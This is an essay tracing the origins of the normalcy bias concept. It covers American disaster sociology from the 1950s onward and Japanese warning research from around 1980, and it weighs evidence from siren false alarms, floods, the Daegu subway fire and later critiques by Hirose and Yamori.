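# Origins of the normalcy bias concept in Japanese and Western disaster research

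## What did disaster researchers see before they spoke of a normalcy bias?

Normalcy bias is the tendency to interpret signs or warnings of danger as part of ordinary life and so underestimate the threat. The usual example is someone who mistakes a fire alarm for a test, or an earthquake tremor for a passing lorry, and therefore leaves late or not at all.

The idea of a normalcy bias is now common in Japanese public life and Western journalism. Researchers began using the name only around 1980, but the observation behind it goes back to American sociologists who, after the Second World War, began asking people how they had behaved in floods, tornadoes, explosions and false air-raid alarms. The Cold War created an opportunity for this work. *The genealogy and trends of disaster social science in the United States* (Daimon and Atsumi, 2019) describes how the federal government of the 1950s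 treated civil defence and natural disasters as one problem. In 1963 the sociologists E. L. Quarantelli, Russell Dynes and J. Eugene Haas founded the Disaster Research Center at Ohio State University, the first institute in the world for the social science of disasters.

### The rarity of panic flight

The public and many officials expected people in danger to panic. Mawson (2005) found that mass panic was uncommon and mutual aid common across combat, air raids, building fires and natural disasters. "Panic flight" here means headlong escape without regard for others. Running out of a burning building is not in itself panic flight, since it may be the most sensible thing to do.

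*Some Legal and Criminal Implications of Research Findings* (Quarantelli, 1988), a summary of some three decades of fieldwork, lists the conditions that panic flight requires. People must be in a confined space and at high and immediate personal risk, and they must feel that they are on their own but believe that they can still get out. An earlier talk, *People's Reactions to Emergency Warnings* (Quarantelli, 1984), describes the last condition as "hope rather than hopelessness", because people who know they are trapped do not stampede. A hotel or theatre fire may meet all these conditions, but a river flood threatening a town almost never does. Some officials still held back warnings because they mistakenly feared setting off a panic.

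### From the first cue to the front door

What the fieldworkers kept meeting was slowness. Quarantelli's 1988 summary puts it in order:

1. People notice a cue and read it as something ordinary. A loud distant bang is a truck backfiring, or building work. A trembling house is heavy traffic or a gust of wind.
2. When a warning comes, they doubt it. They seize on anything vague or inconsistent in the message and take the most hopeful reading.
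3. If the signs persist, and point to a danger that is close, fairly certain and aimed at them or someone they care about, they try to confirm it. They ask other people, above all those who matter to them. An official warning is seldom enough by itself.
4. Once others agree, they accept that the danger is real. A forest fire outside the window needs no such agreement.
5. Most then leave, usually as a family, and they put off going until missing members arrive or they know that those members are safe. Some never leave at all.

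Quarantelli describes the misreading of cues in step 1 as "what has been called the normalcy bias", without saying who called it that. He applies the term only to that step, not to people who freeze, which later popular accounts call "negative panic". He reads the evidence as showing that passivity in the face of danger is "very rare", and he thinks inaction is more likely among onlookers at a bad traffic accident than among people caught in a disaster.

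The summary gives few figures and rests mostly on sudden disasters in the United States. The early studies show in more detail what people did and how strong the evidence for it was.

### False sirens in Chicago and Oakland

On the night of 22 September 1959, the Chicago White Sox baseball team won its league championship. The city's fire commissioner, also its acting head of civil defence, celebrated by sounding the air-raid sirens for five minutes at 10:30 pm. Officially, that steady blast meant that an attack was possible and at least 31 minutes away. Almost nobody had advance notice of the celebration. Four graduate students at the University of Chicago, working with the sociologist Elihu Katz and the university's National Opinion Research Center (NORC), interviewed 241 heads of household across the city. They reported the results in NORC's *Joy in Mudville* (1960).

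Of the 197 respondents who had heard the siren, 28 per cent thought only of baseball. Just over half considered, at some point, that it might signal a real attack, and about half of those felt at least fairly certain that it did. Only six people took protective action. One family dressed the children and started collecting blankets, water and canned food to take under the stairs, and another respondent hid under a table. Far more people checked what was happening by turning on the radio, looking out of the window or asking whoever was in the room. About a tenth of those who thought of a raid telephoned someone, which was against civil-defence rules.

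The responses to the siren are weaker evidence of normalcy bias than they seem, even though half the hearers suspected a nuclear attack and only six people did something about it. The people who doubted that an attack was coming were right, and many of those who did nothing had reasons other than doubt. Among respondents who thought of a raid but never considered protecting themselves, about a third said they had not been sure enough, another third said nothing on the radio or in the street confirmed the siren, and the rest saw no action worth taking or knew of none. Someone who expects bombs but sees no point in going to the basement is not underestimating the threat. When NORC asked people why they had taken no action, the frightened ones were more likely than the calm ones to call action futile or say they did not know what to do.

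Memory may also have distorted the accounts. The interviews began five weeks after the event and took another eight or nine weeks. The siren had sounded some 40 minutes after the game ended, yet more than a third of the respondents who gave an estimate put the gap at under ten minutes. Some insisted that they had thought only of the baseball victory, but later in the same interview mentioned looking up and seeing no planes. By the time they were interviewed, people knew that no attack had come, and some had apparently changed their accounts of their first thoughts to fit.

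The most useful part of the study is its comparison with Oakland, California, where a short circuit set off the sirens at 10:42 on a weekday morning in May 1955. William Scott of the University of Michigan surveyed the response there and found that a very large share of Oaklanders took the noise for a practice alert. Almost no one in Chicago did, although Chicago tested its sirens every Tuesday morning. Katz's team attributed the difference to the late hour of the Chicago alarm and, more tentatively, to Oakland's more frequent drills. If they were right, what people took for ordinary depended on what sirens had usually meant in their own city, which they learned partly from experience. False alerts soon had their own monograph, *The occasion instant* (Mack and Baker, 1961), which examined responses to unanticipated air-raid warnings.

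### The Denver flood of 1965

A flood struck the Denver area on 16 June 1965, and about 3,700 families left their homes. Drabek and Boggs (1968) interviewed a random sample of 278 of these families and reported in *Families in Disaster* that they first responded to the warnings with marked disbelief, regardless of who had warned them.

Drawing on the Denver data, Dynes and Quarantelli (1973) report in *The Family and Community Context of Individual Reactions to Disaster* that 52 per cent of the families got their first warning from radio or television. Two-thirds of those families heard it with other family members. Another 26 per cent were first alerted by friends, neighbours or relatives. Only 9 per cent tried to check with officials. Of the families who were together beforehand, 92 per cent left together.

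Every family in the Denver sample had left, so the sample shows that people who disbelieve a warning may still evacuate, but not how many stayed because they disbelieved it. When Hurricane Carla threatened Texas and Louisiana in 1961, more than half a million people left the coast, but 55 per cent of the population stayed despite four days of warning. Dynes and Quarantelli describe residents who remained to build levees, board up houses or move shop stock upstairs, so staying does not prove misjudgement either.

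They also report that people in places with a tradition of coping with disasters tend strongly to minimise the danger. In his 1988 summary, however, Quarantelli names the same kind of place as the exception, where people sometimes accept an official warning at once. Experience of disasters seems to lead some people to minimise the danger and others to accept a warning quickly, and the early studies did not establish when it has each effect.

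### Disbelief, denial and milling

These researchers used "disbelief" to mean the common first reaction to a warning, in which people do not accept that the danger is real. More evidence can overcome this disbelief, and something evidently did in Denver. By contrast, Martha Wolfenstein's psychoanalytic study *Disaster: A Psychological Essay* (1957) treats denial as a defence against anxiety, in which a person keeps the threat out of mind because the thought of it is too hard to bear.

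Disbelief should shrink as the evidence gets stronger, while denial may persist or even strengthen as the threat becomes more frightening. Quarantelli found that people become more active the closer they perceive the threat to be. This fits disbelief better, at least for most people, but does not rule out denial in some individuals.

The concept of milling has a different origin, in the sociology of crowds. In 1939, Herbert Blumer used the word for the restless, aimless movement of excited people who, like cattle before a stampede, respond more and more to one another and less to anything else. Ralph Turner and Lewis Killian kept the word in *Collective Behavior* (1957) but described a more sensible process, in which people in an unclear situation talk and watch each other until they reach a shared idea of what is going on and what they ought to do. Researchers who study warnings adopted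 this version, and they use "milling" to mean looking for confirmation and talking with others before deciding how to act on a warning.

In his talk, Quarantelli called milling "confirmation", and he argued against treating a warning as a stimulus to which individuals passively respond. People interpret a warning together, and they trust those they know more than strangers. Milling is therefore not simply normalcy bias, since someone who had dismissed the siren as ordinary noise would have nothing to check. Milling also explains only part of the delay, because parents who fully believe that the dam is failing may still wait for a child to come home.

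Fire researchers have since tried to measure how much perceived danger affects how long people delay leaving. In *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues (2015) note that the time before people start to leave a building can equal or exceed the time they take to get out. Their review covers several surveys of people who escaped from the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, with conflicting results. Sherman and colleagues surveyed 1,139 occupants and found that those who initially thought the situation less serious sought less information and delayed longer. Kuligowski and Mileti surveyed 803 and found no direct effect of perceived risk on delay in either tower. Day and colleagues surveyed 240 and found that a strong sense of risk predicted leaving early, but a weak one did not predict leaving late.

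The findings may disagree partly because the teams asked different questions. Sherman's team asked how serious the situation had seemed at first, while Kuligowski and Mileti asked whether respondents had believed that other people were in danger of being killed. All three teams relied on what survivors remembered.

### When doubt is reasonable and when it is a mistake

Kinateder and colleagues treat a building occupant as someone trying to pick out a signal from noise. The person can detect a real fire, miss it, react to a false alarm, or correctly ignore one. Someone who never wants to miss a fire has to accept many false alarms.

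Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 alarm in 100 in an office building is real. When the bell rings, the odds of a fire are 1 to 99, and a worker who doubts the alarm will be right 99 times out of 100. Then she smells smoke, which is 20 times as likely in a real fire as in a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the odds rise by a factor of 20 to 20 to 99, or a chance of about 17%. If she then hears shouting from the floor below, an independent cue of the same strength, the odds rise to 400 to 99, or a chance of about 80%. The last column of the table shows the result if she treats each cue as only twice as likely in a real fire.

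| What she has noticed | Odds of a real fire | Chance of a real fire | Her estimate if she underweights the cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm only | 1 to 99 | 1% | 1% |
| Alarm and one cue | 20 to 99 | 17% | 2% |
| Alarm and two cues | 400 to 99 | 80% | 4% |

She should stop to check only if what she sees could change what she does. Suppose she will leave once the chance of a fire passes 10 per cent, and a clear corridor is 20 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real fire. After she smells smoke, the chance of a fire is 17 per cent. A clear corridor would lower it to 1 per cent, and she could reasonably stay, so a quick look is worthwhile if a fire would leave her minutes to get out. After the shouting, the chance is 80 per cent, and a clear corridor would lower it only to 17 per cent, which is still above her limit. She should then leave whatever she sees, so looking would only use up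 time she may need. With a more cautious limit, checking would stop being useful sooner.

The arithmetic also depends on the cues being independent, and milling can make them dependent. If two colleagues stay seated because each sees the other staying seated, anyone who treats their calm as two separate cues is counting one guess twice. Dynes and Quarantelli observed that people tend to leave where others leave and stay where others stay.

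Only the last column of the table describes a bias. The worker there has the same evidence as anyone else but gives it too little weight, so her estimate is 4 per cent when it should be 80. To an observer, she looks the same as a colleague who heard only the bell and judged it correctly, because both are still at their desks. Telling them apart would require a record of how often alarms in that building had been false, and of which cues reached each person and when. Katz's team in Chicago asked people what they had thought, why they had thought it and what they had done, but had no standard for how much the evidence should have changed each person's mind.

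## Where did the term come from, and how did it enter Japanese research?

In 1988, Quarantelli wrote of "what has been called the normalcy bias". Someone else had therefore already used the term, but it is uncertain who used it first.

The most useful sources for tracing the term are Japanese. In *避難行動における「経験の逆機能」について* (2020), a paper on how past disasters can make people less ready to flee, Nakamura, Nakamori and Hoshina define *seijōka no henken* (正常化の偏見, "prejudice of normalization") as an attitude of fitting new information into the frame of daily life and not accepting that danger is close. They give "normalcy bias" as the English equivalent and cite three works: a 1961 textbook chapter on disaster by the American sociologist Charles Fritz, a 1980 review of evacuation research by Quarantelli, and a 1982 chapter by Shunji Mikami of the University of Tokyo. But they cite these works for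 the idea, and researchers had described the behaviour for years without naming it, so the citations do not establish that any of the three used the term.

The name was in print by March 1986. Noda (1986), in *災害に対する社会システムの脆弱性*, an essay on what makes societies vulnerable to disaster, lists a tendency "called" *seijōka no henken* among the weaknesses of individuals and gives an English equivalent. The word "called" suggests that the name was already in use. Noda describes people who will not admit a danger until it is upon them and who accept hopeful guesses in the meantime. The essay also applies the idea to organisations, which may play down a known danger because facing its full size would make it hard to continue their work.

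An American may have coined the English phrase, which Japanese researchers then translated, or the Tokyo researchers may have coined the term, in Japanese or English, and passed it to Quarantelli. The landslide specialist Nobutomo Osanai (2014), in *正常化の偏見と防災情報の有効性*, calls the Japanese term a translation of the English one but doesn't name an English source. Contacts between the two countries around 1980 would have allowed the term to travel in either direction.

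### The Tokyo group and the Americans

In 1978 Japan passed the Large-Scale Earthquake Countermeasures Act in the hope that scientists could predict a great earthquake in the Tōkai region, south-west of Tokyo. If instruments detected something unusual, a panel of experts would examine the data, and the prime minister could issue a formal warning. No one knew how the public would react, because Japan had never issued such a warning.

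In *災害情報と社会的レスポンス*, Nakano (1981) observed that national and local government had begun to commission organised surveys about earthquakes. Research on how people responded to flood warnings was still patchy, even though floods offered plenty of chances to study it.

At the University of Tokyo's Institute of Journalism and Communication Research, a group working on "disaster and information" studied warnings. Keizō Okabe led the group, which included Mikami. Osamu Hiroi, who later became the best known of them outside the university, was a professor at the institute. Ken'ichi Ikeda wrote with Mikami on how people respond to disasters. Unlike almost all American disaster researchers, they came from the study of mass communication, so they were used to asking what a message said, who heard it and how they understood it.

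Quarantelli's *Development of Collaborative Japan-United States Socio-Behavioral Disaster Research* (1982) describes how American and Japanese disaster researchers met. In 1972, ten American and eight Japanese researchers spent a week together at the Disaster Research Center in Ohio. In December 1980, Quarantelli and three other Americans went to Tokyo for five days and met 15 Japanese researchers, including Okabe and Hirotada Hirose, who later popularised normalcy bias in Japan. Okabe arranged a day in Shizuoka Prefecture, where officials were preparing for the predicted earthquake. Mikami spent ten months at the Ohio centre on a Fulbright fellowship.

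Quarantelli found that Japanese researchers knew much of the American work and had translated some of it, including articles on panic, but that American researchers were "almost totally ignorant" of Japanese studies. As far as he knew, no disaster researcher in North America could read Japanese. His centre collected the Japanese literature and listed 62 items in an inventory with English summaries. Many of the early studies had reached only the police forces and other agencies that paid for them.

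An English phrase could therefore pass into Japanese easily, but a Japanese phrase would have reached American researchers only if someone translated it. Okabe and Mikami were well placed to do so. In August 1982 they took a paper to the World Congress of Sociology in Mexico City about a false earthquake warning that had accidentally given the Tokyo group a long-awaited test.

### The false warning in Hiratsuka

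Hiratsuka is a coastal city in Kanagawa Prefecture, and since 1979 it had been inside the zone preparing for the Tōkai earthquake. To simplify emergency announcements, the city had installed equipment that could play a recorded message from the mayor at the press of a button. An automatic setting could also start the tape 2 minutes and 58 seconds after the power came on.

On Saturday 31 October 1981, the switch was somehow on automatic when the nine o'clock time signal turned on the power. The mayor's voice went out through 45 outdoor loudspeakers and 204 indoor receivers. The night guard realised at once that it was a mistake but did not know how to stop the tape, so all 3 minutes and 45 seconds of the message played.

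In *災害警報に対する住民の反応と警報伝達システムの問題点*, Hiroaki Yoshii reports a postal survey that began less than four weeks later. The researchers randomly selected 1,500 residents aged 20 to 69 from the city's register and received 1,132 valid replies.

Only 34 per cent of respondents had heard any of the message, and half of those could not make out a word. The system was nearly useless more than 500 metres from a loudspeaker, and closer in, echoes made everything unintelligible except the last phrase, in which the mayor asked people to stay calm. Only 72 respondents, about 6 per cent, understood that the authorities had declared an earthquake warning, and all of Yoshii's findings about reactions to the warning are based on those 72.

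Of these, 21 per cent thought an earthquake was about to strike, another 21 per cent thought one would come soon, and 32 per cent suspected a mistake or a faulty machine. The 42 per cent who expected an earthquake amount to about 30 people, and sampling error alone could move that figure by about 11 percentage points in either direction. Well over half the group felt at least a little anxious.

More than 90 per cent turned on a television or radio or paid closer attention to one already on. About 70 per cent waited for another announcement from the city, and 22 per cent went outside to see what the neighbours were doing. Some telephoned the fire brigade, the police or city hall. A fair number also shut off the gas, put out flames or got ready to leave, faster than Yoshii had expected, but almost nobody evacuated. The city broadcast a correction 18 minutes after the false alarm and repeated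 it twice, and about 80 per cent of the 72 said the correction convinced them.

In a recorded warning that a great earthquake was coming, the mayor asked residents to follow television, radio and the city's announcements, avoid using fire, check their water, food and medicine, and be ready to evacuate. He did not tell anyone to leave. Residents who turned on the television, shut off the gas and waited at home were doing more or less what he had asked, so staying at home was not in itself clear evidence of normalcy bias.

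Some of those who correctly suspected a mistake had good grounds. In a real emergency, the experts' meeting would have been on the news before the city announced anything, or at about the same time. An ordinary Saturday programme was strong evidence against the warning for anyone who knew the procedure. Eight per cent of the 72 said the lack of news on television and radio had convinced them. But many residents did not know the procedure, and 18 per cent of those surveyed said they had learned it only after the incident.

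Yoshii does not use the term "normalcy bias". The paper describes the 18 minutes as a period when people were working out what was happening, and it concludes that most residents will not act on a warning from a single source. This is close to what American researchers called milling. It also leads to practical advice that has little to do with psychology: issuing the warning through several media at once, cutting the mayor's speech to a sentence or two, and putting up more loudspeakers.

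As in the Chicago siren study, people described their first thoughts only after learning that the alarm was false, so they may have overstated their early doubts.

### How the bias is supposed to work

In *Human Response to Disasters* (1985), Mikami and Ikeda say that they "confirm earlier findings" that people interpret signs of danger within their daily context and underestimate the possibility of a disaster. Their contribution was an explanation, which Nakamura and colleagues summarise in three steps.

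Take a woman who lives below a steep slope and hears a heavy-rain warning in July.

1. She receives far more information every day than she could weigh from scratch, so she relies on everyday frames to save effort. July is the rainy season, and it rains hard.
2. She notices and looks for things that fit what she already expects. The neighbours' lights are on, and last week's downpour drained away.
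3. She treats what does not fit as noise. Muddy water is trickling from the slope, but she puts it down to a blocked gutter and underrates the chance that something is wrong.

Saving effort isn't a flaw, because without it she would spend every July evening investigating the weather. Searching for evidence that fits what she already believes is more suspect, because it can keep her from seeing anything that would change her mind. Treating the muddy water as noise is a mistake only if she gives it less weight than it deserves, as the office worker does with the smoke.

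Mikami and Ikeda thought misreading the danger was one of several things that kept people from acting. They list six psychological influences: recognising how serious the situation is, knowing what to do, expecting it to work, what people stand to gain or lose by acting, the feeling that danger is imminent, and emotion. They added family circumstances, official advice and how well prepared the community was, based on their surveys of four Japanese communities.

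### Nagasaki and the trouble with experience

The standard Japanese example comes from the same period. On the evening of 23 July 1982, extremely heavy rain fell on Nagasaki and surrounding towns. Nagayo, just north of the city, recorded 187 millimetres in one hour, a national record, and the floods and landslides left 299 people dead or missing. Nakamura and colleagues call the late evacuation in Nagasaki a classic case of normalcy bias, and add that the city's experience of smaller floods had created the conditions for it.

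If earlier floods had been mild, residents had real evidence from their own city for expecting another mild one. Their expectation was wrong because the rain in 1982 was far heavier than in any of those floods. The death toll shows how badly the expectation failed, but not whether people ignored signs that should have changed their minds.

It is hard to find out afterwards why someone did not leave in time, both because memory fades and because asking bereaved families the question implies blame. Suzuki, Saitō and colleagues, in *自然災害遺族に対する社会心理学的援助の方策に関する研究*, interviewed families who had lost relatives in the Nagasaki flood or in an earthquake in the Sea of Japan. Among other things, it eased their grief to see the death as the work of nature and to have others stop malicious talk about who was to blame.

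Japanese researchers later gave the influence of past experience a separate name, *keiken no gyakukinō* (経験の逆機能), or "dysfunction of experience". It means that surviving a milder disaster makes people less ready to flee a worse one. Nakamura and colleagues tentatively trace the name to discussions in a team around Yoshii after the 2003 Tokachi-oki earthquake. They see the idea as complementary to normalcy bias, since some of the expectations that normalcy bias depends on come from experience.

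Responses to the 2003 earthquake also help explain why experience makes some people quick to leave and others slow, a question the early American studies had left open. Among residents of threatened coasts who had some experience of tsunamis, 38 per cent said it had helped them get away quickly, 10 per cent said it had made them take their time, and 20 per cent said it had led them to expect no large wave and stay. Yoshii's team found that experience tended to help when the danger had reached people themselves or their families. It tended to hinder when a disaster had struck the area but nobody had been in danger, because people had in effect learned that disasters there were survivable.

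Typhoon Hagibis was a harder test of this in October 2019. It destroyed 869 homes in the city of Nagano and 257 in Motomiya, but only two people died in Nagano, compared with seven in Motomiya. Nakamura and colleagues surveyed flooded districts in both places and received 229 replies. In Nagano, 82 per cent of respondents had left before the water reached their homes, compared with 32 per cent in Motomiya. Residents of the Nagano districts knew of past catastrophic floods, including one in 1742 that killed 168 people, while Motomiya's best-known recent flood, in 1986, had killed nobody there. Of those in Motomiya who did not leave in advance, 44 per cent said they had been fine without fleeing in earlier floods, and 73 per cent had planned to go upstairs if necessary.

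The survey results so far support the idea that mild experience holds people back, but the answers to another question fit poorly with normalcy bias. When asked whether they had expected their own homes to flood, 83 per cent of respondents in Nagano said they had never imagined it, compared with 57 per cent in Motomiya. Yet Nagano, where more people had underrated the threat to their homes, was also where most people left.

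Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the community accounted for the difference. In the Nagano district of Naganuma, the residents' association had held drills every year and written its own evacuation rules. On the day of the typhoon, its officers went from house to house, starting with those who would need help. Among people who left early, 31 per cent in Nagano said that their residents' association had prompted them, compared with 19 per cent in Motomiya. Because the survey compared only two places, it cannot separate the effect of the association from that of local memory. It does show that people can leave in time while still doubting that the water will come, if someone comes to their door to prompt them.

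### Two Japanese names

The older name, *seijōka no henken*, sounds accusing because *henken* is the everyday word for prejudice. *Seijōka* means "normalization". The newer *seijōsei baiasu* (正常性バイアス) changes "normalization" to "normality" and replaces *henken* with the English loanword "bias", which sounds more technical and less like a moral failing.

The loanword became the usual form in public during the 2010s at the latest, but many specialists went on using the older one. The older name appears in Noda's 1986 essay and was still in academic use when Nakamura and colleagues wrote in 2020. Engineers kept it too. *北海道日高町における防災意識変遷分析と正常化の偏見抑制要因の検討* (Miyamura and Tanaka, 2016) has it in the title and "normalcy bias" in the English abstract. By 2018 the loanword was familiar enough for a Yahoo! News headline about that year's floods in western Japan. On an undated web page, the Japan Society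 of Civil Engineers uses a hybrid, *seijōka baiasu*.

Osanai's account of how the term entered Japan needs a similar correction. He writes that Hiroi and others *seem* to have begun using *seijōka no henken* in disaster prevention around the start of the Heisei era (January 1989). Noda used the term in print almost three years earlier. If Mikami's 1982 chapter contains the term as well as the idea, a researcher from Hiroi's own institute used it about seven years before Osanai's date.

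Osanai may still be right about when people outside the universities began to hear the term. His source for Hiroi is a weekly business magazine article about damage from a Typhoon No. 19. He gives no year, but destructive typhoons with that number struck Japan in both 1990 and 1991. Hiroi seems to have passed the term on from research reports to magazine readers, rather than introduced it.

By then the meaning had shifted. Mikami and Ikeda had been writing about how people interpret signs of danger. Osanai, following Hiroi, defines normalcy bias as the tendency to think that one will be all right even in a disaster, or that a disaster could not possibly happen to oneself. A person can believe this even when there is no warning to interpret. Miyamura and Tanaka similarly extend the term when they use it to explain why residents of a Hokkaido town did little to prepare.

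Osanai goes further and describes the bias as a mental defence against severe stress. His example is someone who finds last year's clothes too tight and decides that they must have shrunk in the wash. The civil engineers' page similarly describes the bias as an automatic escape from the discomfort of knowing that one's house is in a dangerous place. Both describe what Wolfenstein called denial. Mikami and Ikeda's account, in which clear and repeated information should help, is closer to disbelief.

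Yet Osanai also saw that the label did not fit everyone who stayed. Over roughly the five years before he wrote, only 1 to 2 per cent of people had evacuated when the authorities warned of landslides. He thought some of the rest refused to believe that a landslide could happen. Others had reasons for staying, such as never having had a landslide where they lived or having been through heavy rain before without one. The record of warnings gave these reasons some support. A warning was in force for about 80 per cent of the landslides that did occur, but many warnings were not followed by a landslide, and residents cannot tell from home whether a slope nearly gave way.

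## How did Hirotada Hirose explain why people fail to flee, and does the explanation hold?

Hirotada Hirose, a disaster psychologist at Tokyo Woman's Christian University, brought the concept of normalcy bias from research reports to Japanese paperbacks. *人はなぜ逃げ遅れるのか* ("Why people are too late to flee") came out in 2004, and by 2011 he had published at least four more popular books on disasters. He summarized his argument in *大災害時の避難行動* ("Evacuation in major disasters"), an essay written after the 2011 tsunami.

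Hirose agrees with the American fieldworkers that panic is rare, and he thinks misplaced calm is the greater danger. In a fairly safe society people gain little from being constantly on guard, so they treat small oddities as normal variation and ignore them. Someone who responded to every oddity would become neurotic, he argues, and ignoring them usually makes economic sense. But the same habit makes people miss the early signs of a real disaster.

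Much of Hirose's explanation resembles Mikami and Ikeda's, in which people ignore oddities to save mental effort. Hirose adds that ignoring them also keeps people at ease. This makes the bias more like denial, and could lead people to shut out strong signs of danger as well as weak ones. His main example is a fire in which the signs were strong.

### The photographs from Daegu

On 18 February 2003 an arsonist set fire to an underground train at Jungangno station in Daegu, South Korea. (Hirose's essay mistakenly gives the date as 8 February.) A second train pulled in on the other side of the platform. Nearly 200 people died and, according to Hirose, more than two-thirds of them had been on the second train.

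Hirose describes two photographs from inside that second train. In the first, smoke is drifting through the carriage and the passengers sit quietly. Some hold a hand to their nose, and one woman is typing on her phone. In the next, apparently taken soon afterwards, the smoke looks thicker and more people are covering their noses, but the woman is still on her phone. Hirose concludes that people who see signs of danger try to ignore them.

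The photographs are good evidence against panic but weaker evidence of normalcy bias. People who cover their noses have noticed the smoke, and whoever took the pictures presumably thought it worth recording. We can only guess what the passengers believed about it. In lecture slides on evacuation psychology, Shi (2020) gives an unsourced account from a young survivor who appears in a photograph of the carriage. This passenger had not imagined that the fire was so serious and sat still because everyone else did. Then someone shouted "fire", and the passenger broke a window and got out.

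That account supports Hirose in part, since the survivor did underrate the fire. It also suggests that the other passengers' stillness did much to keep the survivor from fleeing, and that one shout was enough to change that. A passenger who has to break a window probably has no open door nearby. The photographs do not show what announcements people had heard or whether they could have walked out.

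Hirose followed up Daegu with an experiment in which he let harmless smoke into a room. When the smoke seeped in slowly, people did nothing to protect themselves, and they were slower to act in a large group than alone. He calls the group effect "conformity bias". His essay gives no figures for either result. People in an experiment may reasonably assume that the organisers will keep them safe. That could explain why they stayed put, but it does not obviously explain why they were slower in a large group.

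Groups can also lead people to flee sooner. In Yuriage, a coastal district that the 2011 tsunami devastated, deaths did not fall steadily with distance from the sea. A map of the district shows small clusters of houses where everyone survived, mixed in with clusters where people died. Hirose suggests that someone in each surviving cluster may have left early or called out to the neighbours. This would need checking against other things that close neighbours share, such as the same road out.

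### Disasters that people cannot sense

Hirose separates disasters that people can sense from those they cannot. Earthquakes shake the floor and volcanoes smell of sulphur, but people need instruments to detect radiation or a virus. When people can sense the hazard, many will leave without an official warning. Hirose cites a survey of 2011 tsunami survivors in the three worst-hit prefectures. Only about half had known of a tsunami warning or a call to evacuate before they left. He notes that the share may have been lower among those who died.

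The Fukushima nuclear accident was different. The authorities widened the evacuation zone from 2 kilometres to 20 in less than 22 hours, and many people fled into areas where radiation was high. They could not tell where the danger was, and Hirose blames the lack of clear official instructions.

This distinction limits how much normalcy bias can explain. The bias can explain why someone takes smoke for a minor fault, but someone who cannot detect radiation has no sign of danger to misread unless officials provide one. The obvious remedy in that case is better information.

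### Veterans of the last disaster

In a 2006 reference-book entry, Hirose gave the name "veteran bias" to the way past experience makes people more tolerant of a new risk. Nakamura and colleagues compare it with *keiken no gyakukinō*, the dysfunction of experience. Veteran bias is mainly about how people judge a risk and can help as well as harm, while dysfunction of experience is about what people do and covers only the harm. Experience can help, for example, in communities inside ring-shaped levees, which have learned a great deal about coping with floods. It does harm when the new danger differs greatly from the old one in size or kind.

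Hirose found evidence that experiencing a disaster can help people prepare when he surveyed two districts of Nagoya in 2009, fifty years after the Isewan Typhoon killed more than 5,000 people in Japan. Survivors feared storms and had prepared for them. People who had only heard about the typhoon from relatives were somewhat less prepared, and those with no family link to it had little interest and had made no preparations. The survivors were also much older than the others, so age may account for some of the difference.

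Nakamura and colleagues collect examples of the harm that past experience can do. In 1983 a tsunami reached the coast of south-western Hokkaido about 30 minutes after the earthquake. Ten years later another tsunami reached parts of the coast within five minutes, and 231 people died. In four municipalities, between 10 and 27 per cent of respondents said the 1983 tsunami had led them to think they had plenty of time. The figure was lowest in Okushiri, where the 1983 tsunami had done serious damage.

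Small floods were so common in the city of Toyooka that residents had a routine of moving the car and carrying the floor mats and appliances upstairs. When the main river broke its banks in 2004, one man had been expecting about a metre of water. In earlier floods he had set out stones to see how far the water rose in an hour. This time it rose too fast, and he says he never thought of leaving. He had watched the danger closely but prepared for a smaller flood, whereas Hirose's account would suggest that he had filtered the danger out.

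False alarms can have a similar effect. Miyagi Prefecture, in teaching material on evacuation, reports that 46.7 per cent of residents evacuated for a tsunami warning after an earthquake near the Kuril Islands in 2006, but only 31.8 per cent did so after another in 2007. Those who stayed the second time said that the 2006 tsunami had been minor. That experience gave them reason to expect another small wave, but staying could still kill them if the next one were large, while an unnecessary evacuation would take only a few hours.

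### Yamori's objection

Katsuya Yamori of Kyoto University's Disaster Prevention Research Institute argues that normalcy bias is not strong while people are facing an alert and develops later, when they try to make sense of what happened. Yamori (2009), in *Revisiting the concept of normalcy bias*, accepts that the concept has helped researchers identify over-optimistic decisions after an alert. But he argues that researchers mistake the bias for a cause because of the assumptions they bring to explaining behaviour before and after an alert.

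Suppose a family sits down to dinner at seven during heavy rain, and the river bursts its banks at one in the morning. The only signs at seven were the rain, a warning on television and neighbours who were also eating dinner, but anyone who knows about the flood will see a family ignoring a disaster. If an interviewer later asks what they were thinking, they may well answer that they never dreamed it could happen, and the interviewer records a case of normalcy bias. This objection is stronger than saying that memory is unreliable, because at seven the family may have had no settled belief about the river to misremember.

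Yamori proposes studying the "co-construction of social reality", or how people together come to treat an event as a disaster. Seiji Kondō, a working journalist, developed the idea in a Kyoto doctoral thesis on disaster reporting. In Kondō's model, residents, officials, reporters and scientists convince one another that a danger is real, whereas in the usual model information flows one way, from experts to the public.

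The dispute matters in practice because, if the problem is a bias in residents' thinking, the natural response is to make warnings faster, more accurate and more alarming. Yamori thinks Japan already relies too heavily on warnings. Shi summarises a "double bind" that Yamori described in 2011, in which officials send messages urging people to evacuate early, but in doing so teach them to wait for a message before they leave. Someone waiting for an instruction may look the same as someone who thinks nothing is wrong.

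In a 2016 lecture, Yamori described an elderly woman in the town of Kuroshio who believed a tsunami forecast and gave up because of it. The government had published the forecast in 2012, with a worst case of 34.4 metres for the town. The woman, who walked with a stick, wrote a poem in which her son promises to die with her when the wave comes. Town staff then visited households and held hundreds of meetings about how each person could escape. About a year and a half later she wrote another poem, about going to an evacuation drill. In March 2014 she left home after a real earthquake at two in the morning, although television had already reported no danger of a tsunami. This is a single case that Yamori chose to make his point, but normalcy bias cannot explain her first reaction, because she had not underrated the threat.

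His team's drills in another coastal district of Kōchi Prefecture also showed delays that were not caused by misjudgement. The team filmed the same couple evacuating on a summer day and on a winter night. After five minutes, the couple had almost reached high ground in the summer drill but were still indoors in the winter one. In winter they took more than seven minutes to leave, having struggled to get a rucksack on over thick clothes, forgotten a torch and gone back to the toilet.

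Even so, Yamori's claim that the bias is weak during an emergency seems too strong as a general rule. The best counter-example is a home video from Mabi, in the city of Kurashiki, during the floods of July 2018. Nakamura and colleagues reproduce part of the conversation, which was recorded as it happened. Water is already under the floor, and a soaked son is begging his father to leave. The father tells him to change his socks, insists that nobody is going to die and that the water cannot come over the bank, and calls him an idiot for worrying about the tide. He was relying on a flood in 1976 and did not expect this one to be deeper. He gave almost no weight to the fresh evidence in front of him, which is what normalcy bias is supposed to mean. One video cannot show how common this is, and this one drew attention partly because the father was so badly wrong.

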